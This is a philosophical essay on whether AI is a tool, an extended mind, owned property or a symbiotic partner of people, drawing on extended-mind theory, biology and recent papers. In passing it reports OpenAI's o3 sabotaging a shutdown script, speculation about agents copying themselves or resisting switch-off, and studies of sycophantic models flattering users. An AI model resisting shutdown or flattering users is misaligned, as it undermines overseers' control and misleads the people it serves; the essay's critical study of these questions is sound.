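Engelbart treated people and their artefacts as one system because that would help in designing better systems. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the bolder claim that some things outside a person's head are literally part of that person's mind. The philosopher Brie Gertler observes that their argument has two parts, one about mental processes and a more contentious one about beliefs.

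On processes, Clark and Chalmers, in *The Extended Mind*, imagine someone looking at shapes on a screen and judging whether they would fit into sockets. She could rotate a shape in her imagination, press a button that rotates it on the screen, or, in some future, use a brain implant that rotates it as fast as the button does. Using the implant seems to be thinking. The button does the same computation, and the only obvious difference is that it does so outside the skull. We can't appeal to that difference, because whether the skull matters is the point in dispute. Players of the computer game Tetris already use such a button. They need about 300 milliseconds to select it and turn a shape through 90 degrees, but about 1,000 to do it mentally, and they often turn shapes to find out whether they fit.

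Clark and Chalmers conclude that when something outside the head does what we would readily call thinking if it happened inside the head, it is part of the thinking. Philosophers call this the parity principle.

The part about beliefs compares two people who go to a museum. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. She believed it was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and goes. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so by parity he too believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, and part of his belief was in the notebook.

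Without some restriction, a person with a library card would count as believing everything in the library. Clark and Chalmers therefore require that Otto has the notebook constantly available, can easily get at what is in it, and automatically trusts what he finds. They tentatively add that the information must be there because he accepted it earlier.

The American philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a mind with being part of one. In their example, a pencil does not do arithmetic just because a mathematician is holding it. They also argued that ink marks mean something only because people read them, whereas thoughts have meaning without a reader. The pencil example misses Clark and Chalmers's argument, which rests on the job the notebook does and not merely on its connection to Otto. The point about meaning is harder to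 answer for notebooks, but it might be easier to answer for AI. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models, the systems behind chatbots, satisfy key conditions that philosophers have proposed for having internal representations. If so, a chatbot's states might mean something without a reader, but the chatbot would then also look less like a notebook and more like a separate mind.

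### Whether a chatbot qualifies

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that people have always built thinking systems out of their brains and whatever else was to hand, and that generative AI is the latest example. He does not think that every such combination is an extended mind. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) describe Digital Andy, a program that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. They collected 58 of his publications, about 980,000 words, and split them into short passages stored outside the language model. The program finds the passages closest in meaning to a user's question and gives them to the model with the question. The model depends on this store for many of its answers, much as Otto depends on his notebook, but Smart and colleagues conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system. If they are right, people who look things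 up with a chatbot don't extend their minds merely by depending on what they find.

A chatbot on a phone is available at almost any hour. It sometimes fails, but Clark and Chalmers allow for occasional failures, since brains also work badly during sleep and drunkenness. But the information has to be available as well as the device. Otto finds the same address whenever he opens his notebook, whereas a chatbot may give different answers to the same question on different days, because its word choice is partly random or because the company has changed the model.

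Chatbots do better on easy access. Asking a question in ordinary words is often quicker than finding the right page of a notebook, and the user does not have to remember where the answer is.

Automatic trust is the hardest of the conditions to assess. Many people seem to meet it; *Human-Centered AI Metacognition* attributes the risk of unexamined acceptance to the fluency and apparent plausibility of AI writing. But it is not clear that they should. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) want people to treat AI as a working part of their own thinking, and they also warn against "cognitive surrender", meaning letting an automated system decide what to believe without reflecting on it. Yet Otto's unreflective trust is part of what makes the notebook belong to his mind. Someone who heeds the warning and checks a chatbot's answers against other sources meets the condition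 less well than someone who believes every word.

A defender of the extended mind could answer that automatic trust can still depend on the circumstances. We usually trust our eyes but hesitate in fog. Inga trusts her memory for addresses but might not trust it for what happened when she was three. Someone who has learned which subjects a chatbot is reliable on could trust it automatically on those subjects, and Clark thinks people will need to get better at judging this. That seems possible, but a chatbot's false answers usually look just like its true ones, with no visible sign like fog to prompt doubt.

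Clark and Chalmers's tentative condition that a person must have consciously accepted the information earlier would exclude most of what people get from chatbots. Otto put the address into his notebook himself. Someone who asks a chatbot about the causes of the First World War mostly gets claims she has never considered, so the chatbot is more like another person informing her than like her own memory. If it reminds her of her dentist's name, which she gave it last year, it does just what the notebook does. Clark and Chalmers were unsure about this condition because people might acquire beliefs without ever consciously accepting them, for instance through subliminal perception. Without the condition, a chatbot would qualify much more easily as part of someone's mind, but a person would then believe things she had never thought of, as long as she would trust the chatbot if she asked.

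Chatbots also write things that are in nobody's memory, and the parity principle only partly settles these cases. If an essay took shape in a woman's head, we would call the process thinking, so perhaps we should say the same when a chatbot writes it. But that does not make the thinking hers. If whole essays arrived in her head, on views she had never held, she might well wonder whose they were. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, think such cases need their own category, which they call "midtended" because it falls between what a person intends from within and what an outside process adds. The term seems to fit a writer who accepts a suggested sentence because she was about to write the same thing, or now thinks she was.

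Gutoreva and colleagues suggest two ways to measure how closely a person and an AI system have joined. One is the mutual information between their decisions over time, which is how much we learn about one's decisions from knowing the other's. This measure is symmetric, so it would be equally high for an assistant that always does what its user would have done and for a user who always does what the assistant suggests. Only in the first case is the assistant plausibly an extension of the user. The other way is to record how far people's conclusions differ from what the AI proposed, which is more useful if people form a view before they see the proposal.

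A chatbot could meet every condition for being part of someone's mind without being a tool. Clark and Chalmers accepted that one person's beliefs could lie partly in another person, as when a husband relies on his wife to remember names. She would be part of his extended mind but not his tool. A hammer is a tool but presumably not part of anyone's mind. So the idea of the extended mind supports the description of AI as a tool less than it first appears to, and people who defend that description may do better to argue about who owns AI and who is responsible for it.

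### AI as property

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson made that argument in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). By a slave she meant a servant that somebody owns, and she later regretted the word because of its human history. She argues that because people make robots, any goals a robot has were either given to it by somebody or acquired in a way that somebody decided. People also have limited time and concern for others, and giving these to machines leaves less for one another. She concludes that we should build robots that we owe nothing to, and treat them as property. For example, a robot's owner should keep a copy of its memory elsewhere, so that nobody has to choose between rescuing the robot and rescuing a person from a fire.

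On Bryson's view, if an insurer's AI system rejects a sick man's claim, the insurer has rejected it and cannot excuse itself by saying that the system made the decision. In 2017 Bryson and two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, argued against making AI systems legal persons because a firm could shift its liabilities on to an artificial person that had no money of its own and that nobody would know how to punish.

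Many legal systems hold people responsible for what their dogs do, although nobody can fully predict a dog. The owner chose to keep the dog and could have kept it on a lead. This comparison is a reply to critics who say that no one can fairly answer for a system that learns, because its makers could not have foreseen what it would do. A similar rule for AI would give firms a reason not to use systems they cannot control.

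Bryson's argument about how to treat AI is a good one, but it doesn't show that AI is a tool. The law has treated human beings as property, and they were not tools. Bryson can reply that slaves had interests before anyone owned them, whereas we can decide not to give machines any. That assumes we would know if we had given a machine interests. People disagree about which features would do so, so a company could build such a machine without meaning to, and its ownership of the machine would not show that the machine was a tool.

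### When the tool chooses the means

Unlike a hammer, an AI agent can divide an instruction into steps, decide which programs to use and change its plan when a step fails. Many people think this shows that AI has stopped being a tool.

Vacura (2025), in *More than a tool*, places the shift from tools people control to machines with some independence at the end of a long development. Sticks and hammers extend the limbs. Levers and pulleys redirect a person's strength, and engines add to it. A crane operator still controls every movement, and attends to the load rather than the levers, as a blind man feels the pavement at the tip of his cane. Industrial robots have their own control systems and can work alone, but somebody planned each movement in advance. Nobody plans a neural network's actions this way, or can fully reconstruct the reasons for them. Vacura therefore thinks neural networks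 are tools only in the sense that dogs are, since we train them for our purposes but they keep some independence. He allows that an assistance system might still work like the cane if it anticipates what the user intends and corrects the movement to match, but he expects users to notice a chatbot's independence in most of its uses.

Vacura gives two reasons for the break, opacity and autonomy. Opacity is the weaker reason, because an instrument can be useful before anyone understands how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. Autonomy seems to matter more, in that the system settles things its user has left open.

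Yang (2025), in *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis*, also sees a break between tool and autonomous agent. Yang, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, criticises the idea that AI will develop smoothly from narrow systems to superintelligence, and compares AI's history to a rock with cracks that have not yet split it. In the Chinese text, Yang discusses a robot-control model from Google DeepMind that could work out which of several objects would serve as a makeshift hammer. Yang takes this ability to choose a tool as a sign that the machine is to some degree a subject.

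Yang adds a test based on switching the machine off. People can throw away a broken tool without owing it an explanation, but a superintelligent agent might respond to being switched off by freezing in fear, copying itself elsewhere or trying to talk people out of it. Yang describes the analysis as speculation about future possibilities, so we can learn little from it about present systems. Yang also conflates whether a machine would resist being switched off with whether we would owe it anything, though either could be true without the other.

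Defenders of the tool view can reply that the robot looked for a hammer because somebody wanted something hammered. Choosing the means is different from choosing the end. A passenger who gives a taxi driver an address and lets him pick the route has still decided where to go. Similarly, an agent that runs all day without a prompt may still be working for a purpose that someone gave it. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) support this reply in *Transforming Agency*, where they deny that language models are autonomous agents, arguing in part that such models do not generate their own norms or goals. Vacura also distinguishes acting without direct human intervention from being independent of human practices, and thinks a machine can gain much of the first kind of independence while remaining tied to what people do and value.

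This is the best reply available, but it defends a slightly different claim from the original, because a taxi driver is not a tool either. He serves the passenger's ends during the journey while having ends of his own, and a trained system may still have picked up aims its makers did not intend. An agent also does too much to be a tool by the standard of Licklider's "mechanically extended man", since it supplies much of the direction and integration that he expected from the human operator.

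The reply also depends on a sharper line between means and ends than exists. A man who asks an agent to arrange his mother's funeral leaves most of what he wants unsaid. Whether there are hymns, who speaks and how much it costs are means to holding a funeral, but they also make up the funeral, so an agent that decides them decides part of the end. In other cases the end is definite, but the means defeat its purpose. If a council told an agent to shorten the waiting list for public housing, the agent might do so without housing anyone, by removing everyone who failed to answer a single letter.

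People can deal with both problems by checking what the agent proposes and correcting it, though Gutoreva and colleagues doubt that this is always possible. During a long task, an agent may go wrong before its supervisor has a chance to step in, and working with it may change how she thinks about the task she is judging. They have not tested this directly, and they concede that claims based mainly on chatbots may not carry over to agents. Still, the reply depends on people being able to tell whether the agent is doing what they wanted. Someone who asks an agent to book a train to Leeds can tell easily. The members of a pension fund that an agent manages for thirty years may have chosen its goal just as freely, but if neither they nor anyone acting for them can tell whether the agent is still pursuing that goal, it is misleading to call the agent their tool.

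## The case that people and AI live in symbiosis

An AI agent that decides part of its user's goal seems more like a partner than a tool, and people who see it that way often call the relationship symbiosis. They claim that people and AI adapt to each other, depend on each other, and both benefit. A carpenter and his hammer do not have this kind of relationship. He may get used to the hammer and depend on it, but it does not adapt to him or benefit from being used.

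Mutual adaptation is the easiest of these claims to support. People learn how to phrase their requests, and companies train new models partly on how people responded to the old ones. However, two parties can adapt to each other while only one benefits. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) contrasts symbiosis with what the political theorist Langdon Winner called reverse adaptation, in which people change their goals to suit their technology. If a school stops setting the kinds of essay that its marking software handles badly, the school has adapted to the software. The makers may have adapted the software to the school as well, but it is not obvious that the pupils are better off.

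The American literary critic Hayles (2025), in *Bacteria to AI*, puts more weight on mutual dependence. She distinguishes cognition from consciousness and attributes cognition to people, other living things, including bacteria, and some computer systems. In *N. Katherine Hayles's Bacteria to AI* (2025), a short commentary on one page of the book, she defines "technosymbiosis" as the idea that the evolutionary paths of people and intelligent machines are now too entangled to separate. She argues that algorithms already affect human decisions at many levels, and that people, other organisms and machines form "cognitive assemblages" through which information and meanings circulate. A hospital ward might be one if a nurse, a heart monitor and a program that ranks patients by urgency together determine which patient sees the doctor first.

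This describes the ward fairly, but it does not show that anyone gains from the arrangement. Hayles does not say that everyone must gain. In The Good Robot's interview *Symbiosis From Bacteria to AI with N. Katherine Hayles* (2025), she explains that her term is mostly positive but, like the biological term, allows for harm. She is also gloomy about where the entanglement might lead. The scientist James Lovelock imagined intelligent machines, free of human commands, recruiting people to help keep the Earth cool. Hayles calls this "wistful" and thinks such machines would be far more likely to try to exterminate us as soon as possible. That is hard to reconcile with interdependence unless the machines' dependence on people is temporary, since a machine that needed people to run its power stations would have a strong reason to keep them alive.

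### Conditional mutualism

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, proposes "conditional mutualism under governance" as a way to make mutual gains last. People get memory, prediction, planning and physical help from AI, and AI systems get data, energy, maintenance and legal permission from people. The mutualism is conditional because partners in nature often turn to exploitation when circumstances change. Governance, which includes audits, monitoring while a system runs, and ways to undo what it has done, is meant to prevent that. Chakraborty rejects obedience, as in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, as the model for living with AI, because people's instructions are often incomplete or in conflict, so a machine can do harm by following them exactly.

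The theory scores each pair of a person and an AI system for reciprocal benefit. It measures, from 0 to 1, how closely what the AI supplies matches what the person wants in its proportions. Then it does the same for what the person supplies and what the AI needs, and averages the two results. This is an odd measure of reciprocity because it doesn't distinguish parasitism from mediocre mutualism. If the AI gets exactly what it needs and the person gets nothing they want, the score is a half, the same as if each side gets a half-match. The measure also ignores amounts, so someone who wanted ten hours of help and got ten minutes scores as well as someone who got all ten hours.

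For society as a whole, Chakraborty combines five terms:

J = αS + βU + γR + δD − λC

S is safety, U is mutual benefit, R is reversibility, D is the AI's freedom to develop, and C is conflict. The Greek letters are weights that set how much each term matters. Chakraborty assumes that society always moves in whatever direction raises J fastest. The proof that J never falls follows directly from this assumption, which is a large one. Real companies and governments pursue their own aims, and nothing guarantees that these add up to steady improvement.

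The simulations use a simpler version with four quantities: human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. With moderate governance, the simulated society scored 0.991 on an index of coexistence and zero on an index of AI domination. Without governance, coexistence fell to 0.320 and domination rose to 0.452. Too much governance prevented domination but left coexistence at 0.352. Chakraborty also started the society from 1,225 combinations of AI development and governance, of which 52.5% ended in coexistence, 40.5% in AI domination and 7% in a state where people and AI were locked together with little benefit. The initial level of AI development affected the outcome more than the strength of governance did.

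The 40.5% figure is the share of points on a grid that Chakraborty chose, not the chance that AI will dominate us. Nobody knows where on the grid we are, or whether real societies follow the equations. Chakraborty calls the runs illustrative and says they measure nothing in the real world. Strict governance scores poorly partly because the coexistence index is high only if AI development is high. A society that deliberately kept its AI weak would therefore score low even if its people were content.

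### What the machine gains

People provide what AI systems need to run, but that doesn't show that the systems benefit, just as a car needs petrol but doesn't benefit from having its tank filled. In a mutualism, both sides must benefit. The other beneficiary could be the AI itself, either because it has interests or in the weaker sense in which a bacterium benefits from having more descendants. It could also be the company that owns the AI.

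Something has interests if life can go well or badly for it. Many philosophers think this requires feelings, since it is hard to see how anything could be worse off if nothing ever feels bad to it, while others think desires are enough. In *A Human-Centred Approach to Symbiotic AI*, Carnevale, Lombardi and Lisi look instead for what Spinoza called *conatus*, the striving to go on existing. They grant that chatbots can learn and improve, but see no sign that chatbots do so for their own good, and suspect that it is therefore a mistake to apply "symbiosis" to AI at all.

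Some later evidence seems to count against them, though it does not settle the matter. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit group, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script that was about to shut it down partway through a set of maths problems. The model could not finish the problems if it was switched off, so it need not have valued its existence for its own sake. A chess program defends its king without minding whether it loses. A lack of striving to survive would not settle the matter either, since a man who has lost the will to live still has an interest in not being in pain. Whether any AI system has feelings or real desires remains open.

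If some AI systems do have desires, and satisfying them is good for those systems, then their makers largely choose what is good for them. A company could train its AI to want nothing more than to fill in tax returns, and every tax return would make the relationship more mutual. We would think little of that defence if someone bred human servants who longed to serve. Hayles instead recommends letting AI systems investigate what they find interesting and refuse what they don't, according to BSLS's *Hayles, N. Katherine, Bacteria to AI*, a review by Catherine Bowden. That would be fairer to a system with interests, though its interests would still have come from its training. If the system had no interests, the arrangement would only be a way to get more original work out of it.

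Something can benefit in the thinner sense without having feelings or desires. Biologists say that gut bacteria benefit from living in us because they leave more descendants. By analogy, a model benefits if its owner runs more copies of it and spends more on its successors. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. On this view, the model benefited from pleasing its users, because their attachment to it kept it running.

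It is unclear what receives this reward. If a company replaces a popular model with one trained from scratch and keeps the name, the product has survived but the model has not. More importantly, this kind of benefit gives us no reason to call the relationship a partnership. A catchy tune "gains" in the same way whenever somebody hums it, and defenders of symbiosis presumably mean more than this by mutualism.

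The company, by contrast, plainly has interests, and we can look up its revenue. Selling a product is not in itself symbiosis, but the seller of a chatbot, unlike the seller of a hammer, keeps running it and can change how it behaves at any time. The philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks make a similar point about smartphones, which they call "symbiotic partners". In a passage that the education researcher Downes (2025) quotes, they say that what a phone does partly reflects the goals of the companies that made it and its apps.

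This is the best-supported answer at present, though it does not exclude the others. But if people gain from AI and the company gains from people, the defenders of symbiosis have shown a mutual benefit between two groups of people, like that between a baker and his customers, rather than between people and AI. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* warns that trades of this kind, which economists describe as good for both sides, often turn predatory, and gives advertising, junk food and social media as examples. Once producers learn which weaknesses in their customers' judgement are profitable, they can gain more by making the customers worse off.

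### From mutualism to parasitism

Brown and Brooks argued in a 2025 article for general readers, republished by ScienceAlert, that this has happened with smartphones. They say phones began as mutualists, when they mainly helped people find their way and keep in touch. Philosophers could then reasonably treat a phone as part of its owner's mind, like a notebook. As phones became almost indispensable, some of the most popular apps came to serve their makers and advertisers more than their users. These apps keep people scrolling, show them advertisements and provoke their outrage, and they collect data to do this more effectively. Brown and Brooks think users lose sleep and have weaker friendships and worse moods as a result.

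They do not deny that phones are useful, and say only that users and phones are like hosts and parasites "at least some of the time". That qualification matters because parasitism requires harm to the host. How much phones damage sleep or mood is disputed, and a person who manages diabetes with one may gain far more than they lose. The term may suit particular apps better, since the same phone can hold a map that serves its owner and a video feed that does not. Brown offers a more useful test in Australian National University's *Smartphones* (2025), where she says that phones often thwart what users say they want in order to serve companies' aims. We can check this by, for example, asking people how long they mean to spend on an app and then timing them, without adding up all the harms and benefits of owning a phone.

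Brown and Brooks base their remedy on the bluestreak cleaner wrasse, a small fish on the Great Barrier Reef that eats parasites and dead skin off larger fish. The wrasse sometimes cheats by biting the larger fish, which may then chase it away or stop visiting. This policing helps keep the relationship mutually beneficial. They conclude that a host must be able to detect exploitation and respond to it, usually by withdrawing whatever the other party gets from the host.

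Companies do not advertise the features that keep people scrolling, so phone users may not notice them. A user who does notice can't easily stop using her phone, because she relies on it to help her remember things and find her way, and her bank and her government expect her to use their apps. Brown and Brooks therefore doubt that individual choice is enough. They favour collective measures such as Australia's ban on social media for children, limits on addictive features, and limits on the sale of personal data.

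Brown thinks it is at least worth asking whether this applies to AI. In ANU Reporter, she suggests that phone users ask themselves "who is benefitting here?", though she admits it is hard to know whether AI tools make people duller or free them to think about other things. But users may mistake exploitation for good service. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 50% more than the advisers did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating somebody. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal dispute with a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted the flattering AI more, whereas a client fish is warned by the bite it feels.

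Responding is easier in one way, because switching chatbots takes a minute. But switching only helps if the alternatives are better, and all 11 models came from a market in which users could already choose. If people prefer to hear that they are right, and companies train models on what people prefer, competition makes the problem worse. In this case, somebody other than the user has to detect the problem, and may also have to respond to it.

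*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) doubts that people will keep the capacity to respond. It counts the relationship between people and AI as mutualism only while people are better off than they were before AI. It argues that, as AI becomes far more capable than people, they lose the leverage that would deter it from exploiting them. From then on, mutualism can last only if the AI is aligned, meaning that its aims suit people's, and the AI will stay aligned only if somebody reliably punishes misaligned variants.

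This seems right if the partner is an AI with aims of its own, though it is unclear who would punish it once people had lost their leverage. Other AI systems might, if people could rely on them. If the partner is a company, the leverage that matters is over the company, and customers, courts and legislatures still have a good deal of it. They need not lose it as the product becomes more capable, unless the company becomes able to do without them.

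### A parasite in a simulation

*Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (Hu-Bolz and Stovold, 2025) proposes detecting exploitation by measuring which way information flows. It begins with a story about a person who wants to know something. She can look into it herself, which takes effort, or ask a machine, which is easy but less reliable. The more she asks, the more the machine learns about her and the more plausible its guesses seem to her. Meanwhile she gets worse at finding things out herself, so she asks more often. Eventually she can't manage without the machine, and it has a steady supply of information.

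Their model is a game with three players, each of which has two possible states. The user knows the task well or does not, the machine is strong or weak, and the user's environment is complex or simple. In each round the user sends a prompt and gets a reply, and then any of the states may change. A formula converts a weighted sum of the current states and the user's action into the probability of a change. Hu-Bolz and Stovold choose the weights, which determine which players influence which. The simulated user learns by trial and error which kind of prompt works best.

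They use three measures from information theory. Entropy measures how unpredictable a player's state is. It is one bit if the two states are equally likely and zero if the player is always in the same one. Mutual information, the symmetric measure that Gutoreva and colleagues suggested, is how much can be learned about one player's state from the other's. Transfer entropy measures how much the user's past helps to predict what the machine does next, beyond what can be predicted from the machine's own past. Unlike mutual information, it has a direction, so it can be used to distinguish a leader from a follower.

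In the run that Hu-Bolz and Stovold label a machine parasite, the machine barely influences the user and depends mostly on its own previous state. On average over 50 repetitions, the machine's state became more predictable while the user's stayed unpredictable. Mutual information rose early and then dropped, as though the machine had tracked the user just long enough to learn how the user behaved. Transfer entropy showed that the user strongly influenced the machine but the machine had very little influence on the user. Hu-Bolz and Stovold conclude that the relationship was parasitic.

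There are several problems with this. The user learned little from the machine because Hu-Bolz and Stovold had set the weight for the machine's influence at 0.1, compared with 6 in the runs where its influence was strong. Information can also flow one way without harming its source, as when a biographer learns a great deal from a subject who learns nothing from her. Hu-Bolz and Stovold also interpret the user's high entropy as a sign that the user keeps a lot of information, but someone who switches at random between knowing the task and not knowing it has higher entropy than someone who always knows it.

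The run does not fit the opening story either, because the harm there was that the person came to depend on the machine, and a user whom the machine hardly affects can't have done so. Two states are also too few to describe that harm. A woman who can work out the answer and a woman who has just read it on her screen both count as knowing the task well. Only the first would still know it next week if the service closed, and the model can't represent that difference.

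A simulation this simple can still show that a lopsided relationship could arise from a few rules, and that transfer entropy would reveal it. Researchers could then calculate transfer entropy from records of real conversations. The simulation can't show whether any real users are in such a relationship, or how many. Hu-Bolz and Stovold say they have not yet fitted the model to real data and plan to do so with user studies. Even then, the measures would show who influences whom, but not whether the users were better off.

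### Better off than when?

How much people benefit from AI depends on what we compare them with. Suppose a translator produces 100 pages a month alone and 120 with AI. Ten years later, she is out of practice and produces only 60 alone. With AI she produces 110, down from 120 because she has become slower at spotting its mistakes. That is 50 pages more than she can now produce alone, but only 10 more than she could produce alone ten years earlier.

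| | Alone | With AI | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| Ten years later | 60 | 110 | 50 |

She was producing less than before, but an experiment that tested her with and without AI in each period would show that her gain from AI had risen from 20 pages to 50. AI would appear to have become more than twice as useful to her.

Biologists have the same difficulty with mutualism. De Mazancourt, Loreau and Dieckmann (2005), in *Understanding Mutualism When There is Adaptation to the Partner*, distinguish two ways to measure a benefit. The proximate response is how much worse an organism does as soon as its partner is gone. The ultimate response compares an organism that has adapted to having the partner, and has it, with one that has adapted to living without the partner, and lives without it. The difference between them is evolved dependence, meaning what the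 organism has lost of its ability to manage alone:

proximate response = ultimate response + evolved dependence

After ten years, the translator produces 50 more pages with AI than she now could without it. Ten of those pages are a gain over what she used to produce without AI, and the other 40 only make up for what she can no longer do.

The ultimate benefit can even be zero when the dependence is total. De Mazancourt and colleagues describe a laboratory colony of amoebae that caught a bacterial infection. At first the bacteria killed many of the amoebae and stunted the rest. After five years the harm had disappeared, and neither amoeba nor bacterium could survive without the other. By the proximate measure this is a perfect mutualism, but there is no evidence that the infection ever made the amoebae better off than they would have been without it. Females of one parasitic wasp species can't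 produce mature eggs without a bacterium called *Wolbachia*. One explanation is that the bacterium already made something that egg production requires, so the wasp stopped making it.

This is awkward for defenders of symbiosis, because they offer mutual dependence and mutual gain as two separate points in its favour. If dependence increases the measured gain, the evidence for the gain may be mostly evidence of dependence. Dependence also doesn't guarantee that the partners' interests will converge. Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, modelled organisms that live inside the cells of others and found that the relationship usually shifts towards the symbiont exploiting its host, particularly if the symbiont mutates or turns over faster. AI models turn over in months, but companies mostly decide which models continue, so the comparison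 is loose.

Unlike wasps, people can also relearn lost skills. If the translator gave up AI, she would lose 50 pages a month at first, but she might be back to 100 after a year or two of practice. She would therefore lose much less in the long term than in the short term. A whole profession might find it harder to recover if those who could teach the skill had retired.

Even the ten pages are uncertain, because they assume that without AI she would have stayed at 100. With ten more years of practice she might have reached 115, in which case AI has left her five pages worse off than she would have been, though still better off than she was. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* compares people's position with their position before AI, so it would count her as a beneficiary. De Mazancourt and colleagues' ultimate measure would not in that case, because it compares her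 position with the one she would have reached by adapting to life without AI. The second comparison seems better for deciding whether AI has been good for her, but nobody can observe it directly. Biologists can sometimes keep an unadapted strain for comparison, or find separate populations that never had the partner, but translators who avoid AI probably differ from those who use it in other ways as well. De Mazancourt and colleagues conclude that only the proximate response is a workable test in practice, but that test would mislead us about the translator.

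The number of pages she translates is not the only thing that matters, either. If she used the hours AI saved her to learn to write plays, the gain might outweigh her decline as a translator.

### More of them, living worse

Biologists measure benefit by survival and reproduction, and by that standard few animals have gained more from people than chickens. Their wild ancestor, the red junglefowl, lives in the forests of southern Asia. There are now more than 20 billion chickens, and they live wherever people do. People get meat and eggs in return, so the relationship looks like a mutualism.

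Yet most chickens raised for meat die at about six weeks old, after living in crowded sheds. Breeders have selected them to grow so fast that their legs often cannot support them well. Toby Knowles and colleagues found in 2008 that over a quarter of the birds in a large survey of British flocks walked badly by about 40 days old. The species has become far more numerous, while most of its members have fared badly. These chickens could not do well without farmers, but that is largely because farmers bred them that way. Similarly, the translator needs AI partly because she has used it for ten years.

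The Victorian critic Leslie Stephen defended raising animals for meat by saying that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig, because without that demand there would be no pigs. The campaigner Henry Salt replied that an animal that never exists is not waiting somewhere to benefit from being born. Stephen's argument might work for an animal with a good life, if existence can be a benefit at all. But it doesn't excuse giving an animal a bad life, since the farmer could have kept fewer animals and treated them better.

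In a relationship between people and AI, either side could likewise grow without becoming better off. If AI systems have interests, running a billion copies of one might be good or very bad for it, depending on what the copies go through. A society with AI might have more people, or a larger economy, while most of its members had duller and lonelier lives than their grandparents. Biologists could correctly call that relationship a mutualism, but that wouldn't make it a good way to live. Even if both sides fared well, one could still object to being under the other's control.

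## Whether people and AI could become one evolving unit

Two species can depend on each other completely and still reproduce separately. Licklider's fig tree and wasp do, since a fig seed carries no wasps and every new tree has to acquire its own. In a few cases, partners have begun to reproduce as one, and some biologists think people and AI could do the same. People and AI would then form a single evolutionary individual, meaning a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits as a whole, so that natural selection acts on it.

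Biologists count changes of this kind among the major evolutionary transitions, an idea John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out in 1995. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* reports their observation that things that replicated independently before a transition "can only replicate as parts of a larger unit after it". Separate genes became parts of chromosomes, single cells became parts of animals and plants, and solitary insects became members of colonies.

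The complex cells of animals, plants and fungi began as a union of two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, one of which engulfed or invaded the other. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the cell's genes, and the bacterium gave rise to the mitochondria, which supply most of its energy. Neither can now live alone, and a dividing cell passes both to its daughter cells.

The biologist David Queller called evolutionary transitions fraternal when the parts are relatives and egalitarian when they are not. The cells of a body are relatives because they come from one fertilised egg, so a liver cell's genes can reach the next generation through eggs or sperm even though the liver cell never does. Relatives mainly need a way for the whole group to reproduce. Unrelated partners can already reproduce separately, and the difficulty is getting them to reproduce together. Despite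 the name, the partners in an egalitarian transition need not end up equal.

A merger of people with AI would join unlike partners. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the evolutionary biologist Rainey (2023) thinks such a merger is far more feasible than a fraternal transition, in which people would become something like bees in a hive. He argues that human societies do not produce daughter societies that resemble them, as hives do. When one society replaces another, he argues, it is more like grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain than a hive producing a new one.

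### What the whole would have to do

Natural selection can act on pairs, each made up of a person and an AI system, only if the pairs meet three conditions. They must differ from one another (variation). A new pair must resemble the pair it came from more than it resembles other pairs (heredity). Some pairs must also produce more new pairs than others because of these differences (differential reproduction).

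People already meet these conditions by themselves, but a person and an AI must meet them as a pair. Suppose one man's AI assistant persuades him to go out and meet people, while another man's keeps him company at home, and the first man has more children as a result. This is differential reproduction among men, but it is also differential reproduction among pairs only if the first man's children get assistants like his.

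Rainey thinks a simple rule could make people and AI one evolving unit. The law would require everyone to have an AI device and parents to pass the contents of theirs on to their children's devices. It wouldn't require adding anything to human genes. Families already do some of this when they hand down phones with the apps and accounts still on them.

A rule like this would be what Rainey calls a scaffold, an outside arrangement that makes a group reproduce as a unit before it can do so by itself. He illustrates this with an experiment on two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. The researchers grew mixtures of the two in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded 30 mixtures and started two new ones from each of the other 30, using about 100 cells for each new mixture. Green cells grew faster, and when the researchers chose the surviving mixtures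 at random, green had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the mixtures closest to an even balance, both strains lasted.

The two strains had no tendency to cooperate, so the experiment shows that outside rules alone can make selection act on a partnership. Based on mathematical models, Rainey expects such selection eventually to favour strains that keep the balance themselves, so that nobody would need to enforce the rules. He expects people and AI to grow more dependent on each other in much the same way, until the law is no longer necessary.

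Rainey considers the objection that a person and a hammer could also form an individual, and answers that AI differs because it learns and responds to its user in real time. That may explain why a partnership with AI would change faster, but none of the three conditions requires learning. Religion is a harder case for him than hammers. The Amish, a Protestant group in North America, have large families, and most of their children stay in the church. Amish households therefore differ from others, produce similar households, and do so at a higher rate, yet few people would call an Amish couple and their faith a new kind of organism. Weak forms of the three conditions seem to be common. A merger comparable to the complex cell would also need the partners to lose the ability to reproduce separately, as Maynard Smith and Szathmáry said.

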